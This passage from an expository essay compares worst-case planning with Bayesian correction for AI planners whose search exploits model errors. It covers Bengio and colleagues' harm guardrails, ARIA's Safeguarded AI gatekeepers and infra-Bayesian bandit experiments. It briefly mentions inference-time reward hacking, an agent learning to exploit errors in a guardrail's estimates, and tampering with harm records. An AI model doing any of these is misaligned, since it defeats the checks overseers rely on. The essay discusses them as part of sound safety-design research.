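Searching 100 plans is better than searching 10, but searching 1,000 is worse than picking a plan at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as optimisation gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when more samples steadily help and when they make results worse.

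Khattar and colleagues found that considering more proposals can either help or hurt. Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from 1 proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator would have raised it to 49.8%. But when the robot had to hand over a can of soda, it succeeded in 50% of trials with 5 proposals and 10% with 75. They ran only ten trials at each setting and singled out this task because it showed the effect strongly. Tian and colleagues' navigation planner also got worse after 11 rounds of search. So the third premise holds in general for the winning plan's score, but it holds for the plan's real value only when large errors are common enough for the search to find them.

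### Scoring each plan with five models

Suppose the designers train five models and score each of the 1,000 worthless plans by the lowest of the five estimates. A plan then scores above t only if all five estimates do, which happens with probability (1 − Φ(t))⁵ if the models' errors are independent. The winner's typical overestimate drops to about 0.7. The benefit shrinks as the models' errors become more correlated.

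| Relation between the models' errors | One model | Average of five | Lowest of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Identical | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

These numbers make the worst-case rule look better than it is. If the errors are independent, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 below a plan's true value, but lowering every score by the same amount does not change which plan is chosen. If the models are equally reliable about all the plans, the average of their estimates is a better guide because it uses all five instead of only the lowest.

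Planning against the worst case is more useful when the models estimate the value of some plans much more accurately than others. In Arbital's example, an agent that averaged five independent estimates of each action would still pick a bad one about 75% of the time, while an agent that used the lowest estimate would do so about 4% of the time. Five noisy estimates of the same action tend to differ widely, which makes the lowest one very low.

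### A floor that search cannot break

The fourth premise has a short proof. If the credal set C contains the true distribution P*, then for every plan f,

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≤ E_P*[u(f)].

Since this holds for every plan, it holds for whichever plan the search returns.

Estimates that are right on average across all plans tend to be too high for the plans a planner chooses for their high estimates. But a floor on expected utility that holds for every plan at once also holds for the chosen plan, and a more thorough search finds plans with higher floors.

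The example with five models shows how much the condition about the truth matters. The winning plan scored 0.7 but was worth 0, so the floor failed. For any single plan, there was a 31 in 32 chance that at least one model underrated it. But all five models will overrate about 31 of 1,000 plans, and the search picks its winner from these. The set therefore has to cover every plan that the search might return, not just most plans.

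### When the truth is outside the set

A plan's worst-case score across a set of models is a lower bound on its true value if at least one model doesn't overestimate the plan. This holds even if that model is wrong about everything else and the set doesn't contain the true model. A crude model can therefore be useful if it gives low scores to the plans that the other models overestimate.

The floor also holds approximately if the truth is close to the set. Suppose some distribution in C differs from P* by at most δ in the probability of any event, and the best and worst outcomes are B points apart. Then

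E_P*[u(f)] ≥ V(f) − δB

for every plan. With δ = 0.05 and utilities from 0 to 100, the true value can be at most 5 points below the worst-case score. Long plans weaken this result, because errors accumulate. A model whose predictions are off by at most 1% at each step can be off by almost 40% after 50 steps, which would lower the floor by up to 40 points.

The protection can disappear if all the models have the same blind spot. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies planners with simplified goals instead of faulty world models, but the problem is similar. In one example, happiness x and beauty y compete for limited resources, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and the true value of a situation is x + y. A planner that maximises x alone drives y to 0 and ends with a total of about 4.2. A planner that maximises the lower of the two chooses about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6, the best possible.

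If a third good, z, counts equally and uses the same resources but appears in neither score, improving the worst-case score can make the outcome worse. Suppose the planner starts with 2.7 of each good, for a total of 8.1. Maximising the lower of x and y raises both to about 3.2 but drives z to 0, so the total falls to 6.5. Neth points out that even a set of simplified goals can leave out something that matters.

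Khattar and colleagues found a similar problem with their robot. They tested a rule that accepted only movements the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. On the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe movements the rule let through rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75.

### Odds that someone can manipulate

Some critics of ambiguity aversion accept that caution is rational against an opponent. Drawing on the game theorists Roger Myerson and Stephen Morris, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that someone buying a used car or betting on a horse is right to be wary of unknown odds, since the other side may know more about them or be able to change them. On this view, Ellsberg's subjects are mistaken to apply this sensible habit in a laboratory where nobody is manipulating the urn.

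Al-Najjar and Weinstein also cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks typical investors are too bold when the other side knows more than they do and too cautious when neither side knows much. A theory that explains caution as a matter of taste does not distinguish these two cases.

A planner's search can be an opponent in this sense even though it cannot change whether the tyres grip or slip. An informed bookmaker need not change the world either, and can do harm just by choosing which bets to offer. A search similarly chooses which plan to put forward, and the fact that a plan scored highest is evidence that its score is too high. Arbital emphasises that this requires no malice, because a search that is neutrally looking for high scores will find the places where the scores are too high.

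A search is only partly like an opponent, because it selects plans with high estimates, not plans with low true values. Suppose 1,000 plans have true values and errors that each have a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate looks about 4.6 better than the average plan and is actually about 2.3 better. An opponent who knew the true values could offer a plan that looked good but was worse than average. So a plan's selection by a search justifies lowering its estimate, but not necessarily all the way to the worst case.

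The same problem arises in auctions. If all the bidders estimate the value of the same item, the winner is probably someone who overestimated it. A sensible bidder bids somewhat less to allow for this, but does not assume that the item is worthless.

### The Bayesian alternative

Smith and Winkler's own remedy makes this kind of allowance. The agent starts with a prior over the true values of the plans and a probability distribution for the errors in its estimates. It then applies Bayes' rule to the estimates before choosing. If both distributions are normal, the revised estimate of a plan is

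α × V + (1 − α) × m, with α = s² / (s² + e²),

where V is the original estimate, m is the prior mean, s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. The less reliable the estimate, the closer it moves to the prior mean.

titotal tests this on 15 well-studied projects, whose errors have a standard deviation of 50, and 15 speculative ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200. The true effects vary equally in both groups. Without the correction, the evaluator picks a speculative project 93% of the time and is usually wrong to do so. The correction multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then picks a well-studied project 90% of the time, chooses correctly between the groups 75% of the time, and saves more lives on average.

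The remedy also works in Arbital's example. If the agent's prior is centred on $0 with a standard deviation of $20, the agent multiplies the reliable estimates by 0.99 and the unreliable ones by 0.04. It then picks a bad action only when that action's estimate exceeds about $300, which happens about once in 500 tries. This method needs only one estimate of each action, whereas taking the lowest of five estimates still led to a bad choice 4% of the time.

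If the prior is correct, search does not make this method overestimate the chosen plan on average either. The planner's choice depends only on the estimates, and the revised estimate of each plan is its average true value given those estimates. This holds for the winner too, so its true value is on average what the planner expects. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation of why the original estimates fail: they are right on average given the true values, but the planner knows only the estimates.

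This result is stronger than the floor because it gives the planner the highest possible expected value as well as an unbiased forecast. A Bayesian can also allow for errors that several models share, whereas taking the lowest of five estimates does not. When the prior is correct, planning for the worst case never raises expected value and often lowers it.

### Searching against the prior

Arbital objects that the remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the errors. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a wide enough search will tend to find it.

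Suppose again that 1,000 plans have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and that the planner correctly believes this. It also believes that the errors in its estimates all have a standard deviation of 1, but for ten unfamiliar plans the standard deviation is really 10. The planner therefore halves every estimate, which is right for the other 990 plans, but it picks one of the unfamiliar plans 98% of the time. On average, the best-looking unfamiliar plan has a revised estimate of 7.7 and is worth about 0.15. With the right error estimates, the planner would have picked a familiar plan worth about 2.3.

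Averaging five independent models does not help much if the planner keeps its mistaken belief about the errors. It still picks an unfamiliar plan about nine times in ten. If it instead uses the lowest of the five estimates for each plan, it picks an unfamiliar one about one time in ten, and it does not need to know which plans are unfamiliar.

A Bayesian can reply that the planner should use a better prior, one that treats the size of the errors as unknown, and estimate their size from disagreement between the models. This approach removes most of the advantage of planning against the worst case in this example. But if all five models make the same mistake about an unfamiliar plan, there is no disagreement to learn from, and both methods fail.

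Error sizes are hard to estimate in practice. titotal notes that we never observe the true effect of a charitable project, only estimates, and that good data exist mainly where uncertainty is already low. The shape of the distributions also matters, because the search selects extreme cases. A correction based on bad guesses could make the choice worse.

Demski also points out that even if the true hypothesis is in the agent's prior, the agent may choose a plan that does badly under it because the plan does well under the others. Demski is discussing uncertainty about goals, but the arithmetic also applies to world models. Suppose ten models have a probability of 0.1 each. One plan is worth 90 under nine of them and −500 under the tenth, for an average of 31. Another is worth 30 under all ten. A Bayesian takes the first plan, which is a disaster if the tenth model is true, while a maxmin planner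 takes the second.

A Bayesian will answer that the first plan is worth the risk if the probabilities are right, and that they would reject it if the disaster were worse. At −600, for example, the plan's average would be only 21. One of Demski's commenters makes a similar point about goals whose value drops steeply when something important is lost. The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the tenth model's probability of 0.1, which affects the Bayesian's forecast but not the floor.

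Both methods need a good list of hypotheses. Demski's main complaint about Bayesian remedies is that they assume one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but the fourth premise depends on much the same assumption. Worst-case planning requires less from its designers because they don't have to supply probabilities, but it gives up expected value.

### From a floor to a choice

A high floor is not enough to make a plan the prudent choice. A plan with a floor of 40 and an average of 41 is not obviously better than one with a floor of 39 and an average of 90. The maxmin guarantee is the best possible by construction, but *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) points out that it becomes vacuous if even the best worst case is very bad. When the designers of the warehouse robot added the model in which the gripper fails, the guarantee was only that the robot would not score below 0.

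According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two options with unknown odds, one leading to $100 or being shot and the other to $50 or a slap on the wrist. He adds that the threat must be realistic, which would exclude very far-fetched models.

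A planner that searches hard may meet the first condition, since its model's probabilities are least trustworthy for the plans it selects. Whether it meets the other two depends on the task. They are plausible for a robot that works among people and has a safe way to do its job, but not for one that chooses between slightly faster and slower routes. Sunstein also warns that avoiding the worst case can impose large costs, forgo large benefits or create new risks. The fifth step therefore follows only for tasks where losses matter much more than further gains.

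Scepticism about high values can also improve a worst-case plan. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) considers decision makers who doubt that even the best option is very good. On the menu with Slide, maxmin chooses Safe, which guarantees 40. If the designers doubt that any plan is worth more than 60, they should expect p to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where Mixed is worth at least 46. If they are wrong, Mixed is still worth at least 30.

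### Caution as a preference and as a design rule

A person with a basic preference for caution ranks plans by their worst case and needs no further reason. The charges of inconsistency and irrationality apply mainly to such a person. But designers who maximise expected utility can also build a planner that ranks plans by their worst case, because they expect it to get better results.

Suppose they compare two planners. On ordinary tasks, a planner that maximises the average over its models earns 60 and a worst-case planner earns 50. On a fraction q of tasks, the search finds a plan that some of the models badly overrate. The first planner then earns −200 and the second 45. Their expected results are

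60 − 260q and 50 − 5q,

so the worst-case planner is better if q is above about 4%. The designers do not need to know which plans the models overrate or by how much. If they think q is somewhere between 5% and 20%, the decision is already clear. Tasks on which every model shares the error hurt both planners equally.

These designers could also be indifferent between Ellsberg's bets. Their reason for caution depends on search, so it doesn't apply to a bet on an urn. It also hardly applies to a planner that compares three carefully checked plans, and it becomes stronger as the planner considers more candidates. A basic preference for known odds would not vary in this way.

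Treating caution as a design rule also helps to answer Soares's complaint that maxmin is cautious about some kinds of uncertainty and not others. A search exploits errors in the model, and randomness that the model describes correctly is not an error. The planner can average over whether forklifts will block the detour if the designers have measured how often that happens, but if they guessed, the search may exploit an error in the guess.

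The objections about changing plans and avoiding information still apply, as drawbacks for the designers to weigh. The designers can also choose a rule milder than maxmin. In *Robust Procurement* (2025), a designer has a best guess about the world but must satisfy a buyer who fears the worst. The designer finds all the schemes with the highest worst-case guarantee, then picks the one with the best expected result under the best guess. In the two-door example, this approach would usually break the tie in favour of the plan that includes learning.

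Milder caution has done well in some experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes language models that generate many answers to each maths problem and keep the one with the highest score from a learned scorer. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. When the score included a penalty for uncertainty, accuracy kept rising. Khattar and colleagues had the robot choose at random among high-scoring movements, with better ones more likely. This raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, but it helped much less when the errors were in the positions of objects.

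A Bayesian can object that the designers should give the planner their own beliefs. They should, if they can write down a good prior over the errors and the planner can compute with it. The argument for planning against the worst case as a design rule is that they often can't. The designers' estimate of q could also be wrong, but selection exploits its errors much less than it would exploit errors in a prior inside the planner. Choosing between two planners inflates the winner's expected result by little more than half a standard deviation of the designers' error, while a planner's choice among 1,000 plans inflates it by more than three.

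## Planners built to act on the worst case

AI proposals for worst-case planning usually present it as a design rule rather than a preference of the agent. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an early example, an idealised agent that keeps a set of its most plausible world models and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. Designers can make the agent more pessimistic by enlarging the set.

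A pessimistic agent tends to avoid anything unfamiliar, so it learns little on its own. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand control to a mentor, which could be a person or an existing policy with a good safety record. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also proved that, given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

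No real computer could run this agent. Later work kept the idea of ranking models by posterior probability (their probability after updating on the evidence) and preparing for the worst of the plausible ones.

### Blocking actions that might cause harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the worst case only to decide which actions to forbid. The agent can choose its actions by any method. A separate check, called a guardrail, blocks an action if its chance of causing harm might exceed a fixed limit.

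They compare the possible theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A guardrail that averages the members' estimates of the chance of harm can miss a danger that only the right member sees. One that uses the highest estimate never underestimates the danger, but a single eccentric member can block everything. They propose consulting only the theories that are still plausible given the data.

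The method relies on a property of Bayes' rule that Cohen used in a 2022 paper with other coauthors. If the true theory is on the list, its posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing the inverse of the true theory's posterior to a share price that never rises on average. If such a price had more than a one in twenty chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect a profit.

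This property shows where to cut off the list. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it).

The sum in brackets is at most 1, so if α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory has at least a 1 − δ chance of always staying on the list. As long as it stays on the list, the highest chance of harm under any listed theory is at least the true chance.

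There is a simpler rule for data that consist of independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory for which

posterior × chance of harm

is highest, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. Since the posterior eventually concentrates on the truth, this estimate is never too low once there is enough data. The proof does not say how much is enough.

Suppose the warehouse robot plans to cross at full speed while a worker is nearby, and its guardrail blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of harm.

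| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm | Stays on the list if α is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tyres grip | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1 |
| The tyres slip | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| The brakes fail | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The Bayesian average is 4.5%, so a guardrail that used it would let the robot cross. The simpler rule picks the theory that the tyres slip, estimates the chance of harm at 30% and blocks the crossing. Using the list gives the same estimate if α is 0.05. If α is 0.005, the list also includes brake failure and the estimate rises to 90%, the pure worst case. But if α is 0.2, only the first theory is left and the estimate falls to 1%, which is less cautious than the average.

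Unlike a credal set without probabilities, the list requires a prior. But the prior only has to be roughly right, because it affects which theories are on the list and not how much each one counts. Designers who worry that the probability they gave the true theory is off by a factor of ten in either direction can keep the guarantee by choosing a smaller α.

A far-fetched theory, such as the model in which the gripper fails, also does less damage here than under maxmin. A guardrail drops the theory if its posterior is low enough. If the theory stays on the list and predicts harm whatever the robot does, the guardrail blocks every action and the robot stops.

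This kind of caution is especially useful when the data cannot yet separate two theories. Suppose one theory describes when harm happens and another describes when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so evidence never changes their relative probabilities. Tampering with the records looks harmless under the second theory. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories, and if the first counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

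### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. The agent knew which of ten features each of the ten arms had. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward, and the agent learned about this list from the rewards it received. If a reward went above a certain threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

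With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the opposite. The simpler rule was about as conservative as the list with a low α, although the data did not meet its assumptions.

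So the cautious guardrails did not clearly beat the Bayesian average. This is less surprising given that the hidden list was drawn at random and the agent's prior correctly treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The test did not include the wrong priors that caution is supposed to protect against. For 95% confidence that the true theory always stays under consideration, α would also have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

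With a large α, the guardrail still often overestimated the chance of harm, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated that chance. An agent seeking high rewards in this bandit will be drawn to those dangerous actions, so a guardrail that is cautious about most actions can still fail on the ones the agent tries.

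Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the risk of a whole plan. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems that a practical guardrail would have to solve. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and they suggest a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's as a remedy. Finding the most cautious plausible theory also requires a separate search before each action. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in those estimates, which is the kind of exploitation the guardrail was meant to prevent.

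### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple (2024) set out a more ambitious plan in *Safeguarded AI*, for a research programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. AI systems would help people write a mathematical model of the setting where an autonomous system will work, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. A "gatekeeper" would let the system operate only with evidence that it was safe in this sense, ideally a proof that a simple program could check.

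The language for these models was meant to represent both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty because, according to Dalrymple, some sets of possibilities do not come with probabilities, or even with a natural way to treat them as equally likely. The robot's crash rate is one example, since a prior that is even on one scale can be uneven on another.

Under one proposed method for checking safety, the gatekeeper would average over the uncertainties that have probabilities and assume the worst about the rest. Designers would still have to decide which uncertainties belong in each group, and in the warehouse robot example that choice alone could make any of the three plans come out best.

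Dalrymple's example of a safety requirement limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. This comparison with inaction removes some irrelevant worst cases, because an accident that would happen anyway does not count against the controller. Dalrymple also cites Halpern and Leung's weighted regret, which similarly compares a plan with its alternatives.

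Dalrymple's proposal, like that of Bengio and colleagues, treats the worst case as a test that a plan has to pass, not as a score to maximise. Dalrymple wanted controllers that perform well in typical situations and a backup that takes over when the safety check fails. The backup could perform worse at the task but would need stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Unlike maxmin, this approach does not give up large ordinary gains for a tiny improvement in the worst case.

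The programme changed course before carrying out this plan. It stopped choosing a team for its machine-learning work, which was meant to train the controllers and check their safety, and moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than expected, and thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without a dedicated team.

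Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. The £59 million programme also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and gave priority to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes in a revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The revised plan still calls for models with both kinds of uncertainty. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as closed a project led by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism.

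By late 2026, the programme was mainly building tools for writing and checking models, with software security as the first application. These tools might eventually help designers specify a worst-case planner, but they do not show whether such a planner would do better than a Bayesian one.

### A worst-case agent and two bandits

Aryal and colleagues compared the two approaches by building an infra-Bayesian agent, which uses the maxmin rule and updates in a way that preserves its original plan. With a single prior and no ambiguity, the agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four simple bandits, as the theory predicts.

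They then gave it a bandit with two arms that each return 1 or 0. The first returns 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities within these ranges at every step, so past results may not help predict the next one.

| Arm | Lowest expected reward | Largest expected regret | Expected reward under a uniform prior |
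| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm. Some of the Bayesian agents it competed against pulled the first and did worse in the worst case, but only because Aryal and colleagues had made them certain of a pair of probabilities that favoured the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pull the second arm. So would an agent using minimax regret. The experiment shows that a bad prior can do harm, but it gives no reason to prefer maxmin to a sensible prior.

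The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps pulling the second arm even if the first has given more reward for a long time. This makes sense if an opponent may be making the first arm look attractive. If the probabilities are in fact fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses an average of 0.3 reward per step for as long as it plays.

In the second experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In some worlds, called risky, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Some are greedy and always take the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability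 and acting as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
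| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the total expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in. When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one that puts the probability of risk at 1%. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

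The numbers fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of a catastrophe. On average, a pull of that arm is worse than a pull of the other arm by 9.6. In a safe world, the gap between the worse arm and the better one is 0.4 per pull. So the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trapped arm once in a risky world, and in a safe world it pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

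From these costs we can work out how wrong a prior has to be before it does harm. If an agent knows which arm pays better and thinks the world is risky with probability q, its expected gain from taking that arm is

0.4 × (1 − q) − 9.6 × q = 0.4 − 10q.

A greedy Bayesian takes the higher-reward arm only if q is below 4%. A prior of 50%, the obvious choice for someone who knows nothing, would have made it about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian that failed was nearly sure there was no risk.

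The greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior is the same agent in both groups of worlds, so the table also gives a rough idea of when caution helps. The infra-Bayesian agent does about 600 better than that agent in a risky world and about 39 worse in a safe one. If these medians are typical, it does better overall when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer who knew whether the true share was above or below 6% would already have much of the information needed for a good prior.

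### What such small problems can show

The bandits show that a program can combine ordinary probabilities with a worst case and update both, at least when there are few hypotheses. They also quantify a trade-off that the theory predicts. But they lack most of the features that make worst-case planning attractive or troublesome.

The bandits have only two arms, so there is no large search that could find a plan whose value the model overstates. The agents also know all the relevant possibilities, including the true one, so the bandits do not test the case that infra-Bayesianism was designed for.

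In a bandit problem, an agent's choice affects what it learns but not which options it has next. The agent never has to commit to a route, give up a hedge or decide whether to wait for a report. The experiments therefore hardly test whether the update rule solves the problem of reversed plans. Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several steps to future work.

### A drive past three hazards

Löhr and colleagues tested their method for learning credal sets on a task that requires a plan with several steps. A simulated car has to reach a target on a grid. The short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A longer detour is safe, but the short route has the higher expected reward despite the crashes. The car plans its route from a fixed set of past observations, which cover the ordinary cells well but include only a limited number of visits to each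 hazardous cell.

They compared three planners. The first estimates each cell's crash probability from the observed frequency and maximises expected reward. The second uses the same estimates but judges a route by conditional value at risk, which is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The third also uses conditional value at risk, but gives each cell a credal set of crash probabilities instead of a single estimate.

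| Planner | Before the data include a crash | Once the data show the hazard clearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single estimate, expected reward | Short route | Short route |
| Single estimate, value at risk | Short route | Detour |
| Credal set, value at risk | Detour | Detour |

The planner with credal sets never crashed, regardless of how much data it had. The second planner failed because it took the absence of recorded crashes as proof that there was no danger. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash on about 10% of visits, so a record of five visits to each cell still has about a one in five chance of containing no crash.

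This is better evidence for credal sets than the bandits provide, because the failure comes from an ordinary shortage of data instead of a badly chosen prior. But none of the three planners that Löhr and colleagues included is Bayesian or based on regret. A Bayesian planner that started out treating every crash probability as equally likely would, after five safe visits to each cell, put the chance of a crash on the next visit to a given cell at 1/7, and the chance of at least one crash on the short route at about 37%. That is higher than the true figure, so a Bayesian planner that also used value at risk would probably have taken the detour too.

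The successful planner is also more cautious than plain maxmin. Once the car has enough data to estimate the crash probabilities accurately, its credal sets are narrow and maxmin is almost the same as maximising expected reward. A maxmin planner would then take the short route and crash on about 27% of drives. The credal set therefore protects the car only while data about the hazard are scarce. After that, the car takes the detour only if the planner also uses value at risk or its designers give a crash a low enough utility.
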